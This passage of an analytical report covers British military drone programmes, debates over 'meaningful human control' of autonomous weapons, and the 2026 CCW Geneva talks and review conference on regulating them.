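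Only parts of the web exist so far. The ministry expected a first usable version of its foundation, a cloud system for secret data, later in 2026. British troops in Estonia already use Project ASGARD, which links drones, vehicles, AI and weapons so that the Army can find and strike targets faster. The Army spent about £100 million on ASGARD in two years and will get £370 million more over the next four. The ministry reports that ASGARD has shortened the time from detection to strike, but gives no figure for wrong targets.

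A network like this gives an officer more combinations of sensor and weapon to understand. If any of 20 types of sensor can send targets to any of 15 types of weapon, there are 300 possible pairs. An officer who knows that one radar often confuses trucks with launchers may receive the next target from a drone with different faults.

### Eight drones in Wales

A 2026 trial in Wales is the clearest British example of a person approving an attack by several machines. According to izvestia.kiev.ua, a Ukrainian site summarising a Telegraph report, British defence companies built a swarm of eight quadcopters in four months, with Ukrainian help. The drones took off by themselves. Two scouts flew ahead and scanned the ground, while the others tracked targets that stood in for a column of armoured vehicles. A human operator then gave permission to attack, and the swarm carried out a simulated bombing.

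The developers say that the software only finds and tracks targets and that the operator alone can order the attack. That puts a human in the loop, whereas the drone in the Swedish test chose and attacked a target while a pilot stood by.

The published account does not specify whether the operator approved one vehicle, several, or the whole column. The difference would matter in a real attack, for example if a civilian bus had joined the column.

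| What the operator approves | What the software decides | What happens to the bus |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | Which drone attacks it | Safe, unless the software confuses it with the approved vehicle |
| Several marked vehicles | Which drone attacks which vehicle | Safe, unless the software confuses it with one of them |
| The column | Which vehicles belong to the column, and which drone attacks each | The software may treat it as part of the column |

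The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of vehicles approved together. Suppose the software identifies each vehicle correctly 95 per cent of the time. An operator who relies on it to approve one vehicle runs a 5 per cent risk of a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that six identifications are all correct is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, so approving six vehicles together carries a 26 per cent risk of at least one mistake. The risk may be lower for a column of tanks, because the surrounding tanks make each one easier to recognise. But software that relies on the surrounding vehicles could also mistake an ambulance travelling with tanks for a military target.

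British policy could allow all three kinds of permission, though under JSP 936 the developers would have to state which kind they had built. American policy would probably count a particular column as a "specific target group" and classify the swarm as semi-autonomous.

The need for speed is a poor reason to approve the column as a single target. Armoured vehicles moving at 10 metres a second take more than eight minutes to cover 5 kilometres, which gives an operator time to spend a minute on each of six vehicles. The operator could also give a permission that lists the vehicles already seen and expires after two minutes. The swarm could then attack all six at once, but would need new permission to attack a seventh.

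The trial showed that a swarm can find a target and wait for an order. Because the targets were mock-ups and the strike was simulated, it gave much weaker evidence of whether an operator would notice that the swarm had selected the wrong vehicle.

### Waiting for the money

Applied Intuition, one of the companies involved, had flown more than 200 tests and was waiting for the ministry to decide on further funding. The Defence Investment Plan was due in autumn 2025, but the ministry and the Treasury could not agree on it. Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) reports that the ministry published the plan on 30 June 2026. Prime Minister Keir Starmer, who launched it, had announced his resignation eight days earlier, according to Army Technology (2026).

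Swarms are one of four priorities for Taskforce RAID, a new unit meant to get AI to the armed forces quickly. The UK Ministry of Defence is giving the unit £100 million over four years. Another £50 million will pay for equipment that aircraft can launch, such as swarms of small drones. The ministry's description of these funds does not name the companies that will receive the money, and there seems to have been no public decision on the Welsh swarm by early December.

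The delay held up the project but did not change who approves an attack. It gave the ministry time to specify what a single approval may cover, but there is no public sign that the ministry did so.

### What the £5 billion buys

The plan covers £298 billion of defence spending over four years, £15 billion more than earlier estimates, according to Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026). Over £5 billion is for uncrewed systems. In the UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, the defence secretary, Dan Jarvis, called this Britain's largest ever investment in drone warfare.

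Nearly two-fifths of the total, £1.95 billion, has little to do with weapon release. Of this, £1.1 billion is for mine hunting, £310 million for new Army surveillance equipment, £310 million for a new Uncrewed Systems Centre, and £230 million for protecting seabed cables and pipelines.

The centre could still affect human control, because the ministry wants it to manage common standards and assurance methods for uncrewed systems. This work needs funding, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record the warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical checks.

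Project NYX is more directly relevant to weapon release. The Army is to get up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030, at a cost of £220 million, to operate alongside its Apache attack helicopters. If the Apache's two-person crew has to approve the drones' attacks, it will have to do so while flying and fighting, the same problem a fighter pilot has when directing several uncrewed jets. Apaches also fly low to hide from radar, and the hills that hide them can block a radio link to a drone on the other side. An operator on the ground would have more time for each decision but would need a relay or a satellite to reach the drones. The plan's description of NYX does not settle whether the Apache crew or a ground operator will approve an attack.

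To help pay for its new equipment, the Army will start retiring its Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters early, from 2027. The ministry counts NYX and the new surveillance drones among the investments that offset the loss. Although the rules stay the same, whoever approves an attack may therefore hear less often from a crew that has seen the target and depend more on pictures from a drone.

### The DragonFire laser

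DragonFire is a laser that Britain is developing to shoot down drones from warships. HeadTopics' *UK MoD Cuts DragonFire Laser Weapons Budget and Orders*, a summary of a Daily Mail report, puts its budget at £500 million instead of about £1 billion. The ministry has reportedly ordered two lasers instead of four, under a £316 million contract, and the first will enter service in 2028 instead of 2027.

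Official figures support part of this. In *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, published in 2025, the UK government promised nearly £1 billion during this Parliament for directed energy weapons, which include lasers and radio-frequency weapons. The 2026 plan provides £490 million over four years. The periods differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The halving applies to directed energy weapons as a whole, so DragonFire's own funding may have fallen by more or less than half. HeadTopics also reports that the ministry has halted Project Ealing, which was developing a radio-frequency weapon. In the plan, the ministry still expects DragonFire to be on destroyers from 2027.

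This cut has no clear effect on human authorisation, because the choice between a laser and a missile does not determine whether a person must approve the shot. Each laser shot reportedly costs less than £10, so a ship without the laser may have to use much more expensive missiles against drones.

### Should people always choose the targets?

While the plan was delayed, officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Semafor on 1 June 2026. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

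The 2022 policy contains no such requirement, since a person may instead set limits within which the weapon chooses. The officials may have meant the usual practice, or the public's understanding of the policy. An enemy's indifference to human control is a weak argument by itself. It matters if human approval makes British forces lose, which is plausible against a hypersonic missile but much less so against a slow armoured column.

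Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said that machines might in some circumstances decide by themselves to strike, and that Britain must be able to take the human out of the loop when needed. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg reports his remark in its summary of a Guardian interview with David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Carns's remark goes no further than the ministry's example of the ship. He had left the government before it presented the plan to Parliament.

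In 2014 Omand chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants or attack proportionately. He now thinks that a machine can attack lawful targets, including people, in a way that reflects sound moral reasoning, provided that humans keep some oversight. He changed his mind because of the growing speed of war and the arrival of generative AI.

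Omand argues that people will inevitably move from in the loop to on the loop, because there will be no time in battle to approve each attack. They would instead exercise moral control before each mission by weighting six variables, such as the expected proportion of civilians near the target. The drone would use these weights to decide. Omand expects this to result in fewer civilian casualties than leaving the decision to people who have only seconds to choose.

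The idea's advantages are that a commander would have to make moral choices explicitly and in advance, and investigators could later examine the settings. But weights have a flaw, as an invented example with three variables shows. In it, the drone attacks anything that scores at least 0.70.

| | Military value (weight 50%) | Confidence in identification (30%) | Safety of civilians (20%) | Score |
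|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command vehicle in a crowded market | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Supply truck on an empty road | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The drone attacks the vehicle in the market and spares the truck, because the vehicle's high military value makes up for the danger to civilians. A commander could prevent this with a fixed limit, such as no attack if more than two civilians are likely to die. That would be safer, but even two deaths may be disproportionate if the target is an empty truck. Whoever set the limit would also have to do so without having seen either place.

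### Objections from lawyers, peers and campaigners

Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, accepts that existing systems such as Phalanx have autonomous features but points out that a human operator controls them. Breeze argues that complying with humanitarian law becomes harder as weapons advance towards high autonomy. This legal objection does not rule out Omand's system, but its designers would have to show that preset weights can do what an operator's judgement does now.

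A House of Lords committee reached a similar view in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. It asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and to keep human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* emphasised the UK's work with allies on norms and standards for military AI. A definition would have made it easier to tell whether the changes under discussion in 2026 broke with existing policy.

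Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, told The Guardian that Omand's position was as ridiculous as it was dangerous. He said that AI only processes data and cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether a death is proportionate to the military advantage. His claim about distinguishing civilians from combatants is too sweeping, because software can often tell a tank from a bus. It is much stronger for people, since a surrendering fighter may look almost the same as one who is still fighting. His point about proportionality is also strong, because Omand's machine would only apply a judgement that a person had made before the situation arose.

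### Has the policy changed?

The written policy did not appear to have changed as of early December 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) presents the 2022 principles and JSP 936 as the basis of the ministry's approach. In March 2026 the government's website still carried the ministry's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* without a withdrawal notice, and no successor seems to have been published since.

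A revision is under way, however. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show that officials discussed an update to the responsible AI policy with the ministry's ethics advisers that December. In the investment plan, the ministry promised new frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, two years after its publication.

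In November Harv Smyth, the head of the Royal Air Force, proposed "autonomy, not flesh" as a motto for modern war, but added that AI would not replace responsibility for military decisions, according to 24 Chasa. A commander can be responsible for a swarm without approving its targets, so his statement does not settle whether a human must approve them.

The ministry could already let a drone choose its own targets if it decided that preset limits were enough human involvement for the mission. The new frameworks could narrow that freedom by specifying when a person must approve each target, or widen it by dropping the promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

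## The Geneva talks and meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted in JSP 936, comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. In April 2013 the group replied that this meant little without an explanation, and called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Many delegates were using the phrase by May 2014, when states held their first talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

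### Attempts at a definition

The group Article 36 argued that a machine should not use force without human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it is not really in control. In 2016 Richard Moyes, one of the group's founders, listed what control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, its purpose and its surroundings. A person must exercise timely judgement and be able to intervene, and somebody must be accountable for the result.

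Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, proposed a looser standard in 2015. Operators should make a conscious decision, know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a tested weapon. The standard does not require that operators be able to intervene after launch, so an ordinary homing missile can meet it.

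The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most developed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will on which people control their actions if those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
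- *Tracing*: its actions must be traceable to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

One way to check tracking is to change a fact and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes as its commander would want. Suppose the commander of a Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar signals, wants to destroy air-defence radars and spare civilians. If the radar belongs to a weather station, its signal should not match Harpy's list of target signals, and Harpy flies on. If an ambulance parks beside an air-defence radar, the commander might call off the attack, but Harpy dives anyway because it detects only radar signals.

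Tracing depends on what the people who set up the weapon understand. Suppose a technician loads the list of signals and an officer chooses the area. The technician knows that an old type of radar on the list is also used at some civilian airports, and the officer knows that the area contains an airport. If they never talk, neither will understand that Harpy may attack the airport's radar, even if both made their decisions carefully.

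| | Harpy over an empty desert | Harpy over the edge of a town |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the wish to destroy radars | Yes | Yes |
| Tracks the wish to spare civilians | Yes, because the chosen area contains none | No |
| Traces to a person who understands it | If someone knows both the signals and the area | If someone knows both the signals and the area |
| Lets a person intervene after launch | No | No |

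The philosophers' account implies that a well-informed commander can have meaningful control of Harpy in the desert but not near the town. Under Moyes's list, Harpy has a problem in both places because nobody can intervene after launch. The philosophers do not require a button or a radio link, and having one does not guarantee control. An officer who approves a name on a list after 20 seconds may satisfy neither of their conditions.

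### Too vague or too strict

Critics often complain that "meaningful human control" is too vague for a rule, since every government can endorse it and then decide what it means. The United States, which prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", also objects to the word "control". In a paper for the 2018 talks, it argued that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, by approving whatever the weapon recommends. This is a good objection to defining control as a person firing the weapon, but Article 36 had already made almost the same point about the person who presses the button.

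Horowitz and Scharre warned that a precise definition of meaningful human control could rule out weapons that militaries have used for decades. If control requires a person to see the target and be able to stop the attack until the last moment, the definition excludes the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, many radar-homing missiles and much ordinary artillery.

Crootof, the law professor who later wrote about the Minab strike, answered the first complaint in 2016 by arguing that vagueness had helped states with different aims to start talking, and that humanitarian law sets a minimum every interpretation must meet. Lawyers also work with other vague words, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. The usual answer to the second complaint is that people can control a weapon through limits set beforehand, as with Phalanx in automatic mode. The Patriot shootdowns also showed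 that long use doesn't prove a weapon is well controlled.

These replies work well for a general principle but less well for a ban, because a manufacturer has to know whether its next product will be legal. The central disagreement is also about substance as well as wording. In a 2025 consultation, the chair of the Geneva talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target. The alternative he raised, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was that people may sometimes exercise judgement earlier and more indirectly.

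### The ICRC's proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids much of the vagueness by proposing two bans and a set of limits, first published in 2021. One ban would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Weapons whose software keeps learning during use are the clearest example.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, covering any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording resembles that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. A weapon that targets tanks would remain legal, even though tanks have crews, because its target profile describes a vehicle.

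The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons in four ways:

- *Target*: only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- *Area and duration*: limits on where and how long the weapon operates, and on the number of attacks.
- *Situation*: no use where civilians or civilian objects are present.
- *Supervision*: a person who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

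The limit on targets deals with objects whose status can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but is protected again once it returns to carrying passengers. A tank's status does not change in this way. Harpy's usual targets would meet this limit, but a Harpy with no link to an operator would have difficulty meeting the requirement for supervision. Russia's V2U drone, whose software reportedly recognises human activity, would probably fall under the ban on targeting people if it uses that function to choose targets.

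The main argument for that ban concerns people who are no longer lawful targets, such as wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

Omand, the former head of GCHQ, believes that a machine could attack people lawfully, and an army short of soldiers has a reason to want one. But no public test seems to have shown software reliably recognising a surrender, so the ICRC has the stronger argument for now. Enforcement is a more serious problem. A software update could turn a drone that recognises trucks into one that recognises people, and an inspector looking at the outside would see no change.

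According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The Convention contains mostly general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol binds only the states that accept it.

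The Convention has 128 parties, including the main military powers, among them the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a decision that the other 127 support. They have still managed to agree on a ban before. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Agreement on autonomous weapons is harder because several parties have already invested heavily in them.

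In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts, which any party could join, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning possible contents for an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

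### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus at the end of a session that began on 31 August 2026. The official date is 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair proposed on the evening of the 4th to "stop the clock" so that the delegates could finish. This diplomatic custom probably explains the difference in dates.

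Paragraph 25 of the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described it as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Before the report's adoption, the chair explained that the final test is what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that could attack alone is an autonomous weapon even if its buyer does not plan to let it. The Pentagon's directive leaves that case open.

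The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that receives only a class of targets and picks individual objects from it counts as autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction. However, Türkiye's delegate noted that the description does not bind states in later talks.

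Paragraph 36 deals with the human role. The chair's earlier draft had required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the word "meaningful" had already gone. Campaigners noticed this, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event held during the session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. By the last day the phrase was "control and human judgment".

The new word order puts "human" only before "judgment", so a government could claim that software may exercise control as long as a person has exercised judgment at some point. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the experts to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye said the phrase creates no new legal standard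 and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase.

Draft measures under this paragraph were more concrete, and included the ability to deactivate the weapon and assurances that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters. A drone that replaces a lost target with another from its list would comply if the commander had approved the whole list. Türkiye similarly said that the paragraph allows autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised.

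### The last-day changes

On the morning of the last day, it was uncertain whether the countries would agree on any text (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each of the two delegations included about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number that many other countries sent.

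Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". It lists these deletions:

- references to the design and development of weapons;
- references to international law other than humanitarian law;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

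The last group is most directly relevant to weapon release. A commander who approves a class of targets for two hours relies on a prediction of what the weapon will do. Explainability and traceability matter after a mistake, when investigators need to know why the weapon selected its target and who approved the settings. Without the references to design and development, the text contains less about what engineers must build into the weapon before a commander receives it.

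One of the main prohibitions probably survived, so the loss is smaller than the list suggests. Paragraph 32 of the July draft banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still referring to a paragraph 32 that sounded binding. A wildly unpredictable weapon would presumably still break that rule, but reviewers would have no separate reliability requirement to apply to a weapon that usually works and sometimes fails.

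The Washington Post also reported the deletion of a provision requiring humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. This would be the most important change, but Human Rights Watch does not list it. Taken literally, the provision would have banned autonomous weapons altogether, because a weapon no longer selects targets by itself if a person reviews every one. The actual wording may therefore have been narrower.

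The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions, so their reasons are partly guesswork. A lawyer could defend some of the cuts by arguing that the text should restate existing law and that no treaty requires an artillery shell to be explainable. Some of the cuts also came before the last day. The ICRC pointed out in August that the July draft had already dropped the restriction to targets that are military by nature, which the December version had included.

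### What the governments want

The United States and Russia argued in March 2026 that existing law is sufficient without a new binding instrument, according to ThePrint. The United States also considers any fixed form of human control a mistake. Russia agrees that humans should keep control but has argued in past sessions that each state should decide how.

Israel also opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. At earlier sessions it argued that autonomy can protect civilians by making attacks more accurate, and that people exercise judgment at every stage from a weapon's design to its use. The accuracy argument may be right for some weapons, but it supports testing and limits at least as well as it supports having no treaty.

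China has said for years that it would accept a ban on some autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it called a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any weapon that an army wants to buy, and an abort button would be enough to exempt one. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules in November 2026 but does not name China.

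European governments are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland want to negotiate a binding instrument now. France looked for a compromise combining binding rules with non-binding measures, as HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports. This follows a 2022 proposal by France, Germany and several other European states to ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest.

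The number of countries supporting negotiations grew quickly, from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later. Of those 76, 70 were parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128 parties. By November, around 100 countries supported negotiations, which would have been enough under a two-thirds rule. Because decisions require consensus, the added support strengthened the majority's argument but gave it no power to decide.

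### The November conference

Parties to the Convention hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted the negotiations to take one year. HeadTopics reports that the United States proposed five years.

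Russia held up the conference from the first day. It objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, so delegates had to continue informally. Later in the week it asked for changes to the draft report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The United States also resisted a negotiating mandate, according to a Swissinfo article quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

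Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said they settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English-language reports, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), use "elaborate". The difference may only be in translation, since Yeni Şafak was relaying a Swiss broadcaster.

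Early on 21 November the parties agreed to develop an instrument within two years. Anews reports that the experts will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

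Nakamitsu has a point, because the previous group could only formulate elements, while the new one is supposed to produce an instrument and give an opinion on its legal force. But a recommendation needs the agreement of the same states that refused the word "negotiate", and any one of them can refuse again in 2028. The mandate is best understood as a commitment to finish a document, which may be a set of voluntary guidelines.

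The experts' mandate concerns weapons that select and engage targets, so it mostly excludes software that recommends targets to a person, as Maven does, and a treaty would probably leave the same gap. Such a treaty could ban a drone that picks a school as its target without restricting an officer who approves the same school from a list made by software. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

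### A treaty outside the Convention

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The resolution is not binding. The Convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states have no vote in its decisions.

States frustrated by the consensus rule have negotiated weapons treaties in other forums before. After talks under the Convention produced only weak limits on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban. They signed it in Ottawa 14 months later, and more than 160 states eventually joined. A similar group banned cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

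| | Protocol under the Convention | Treaty outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block the text? | Any of the 128 parties | No single state, if the rules allow a vote |
| Likely content | Close to existing law | Could include the ICRC's two bans |
| Likely members | Perhaps some major military powers | Mostly states that already want a ban |
| Earliest result | A text in 2028, if nobody blocks it | Perhaps one to two years after talks start |

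The objection to a separate treaty is that it would not bind the states that matter most. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and five countries bordering Russia announced in 2025 that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Autonomous weapons matter more to modern armies than mines do, so the pressure to stay out or withdraw would probably be greater. Members would also struggle to verify compliance, since the forbidden function may exist only in software.

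Supporters can reply that a protocol under the Convention would not bind the major powers either unless they accepted it. A treaty can also affect countries that reject it at first. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the vote on it. If a European ally belonged to a ban on weapons that target people, its officers could not lawfully approve their use in a joint operation, and American planners would have to take that into account. Companies in member states might also have to stop making components for them.

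States could pursue both routes by spending the next two years on the Geneva text while preparing negotiations elsewhere. Those preparations would give opponents of binding rules a reason to compromise. But the governments most committed to binding rules might put their effort into the outside treaty and leave the Geneva talks to states that prefer a weak protocol.
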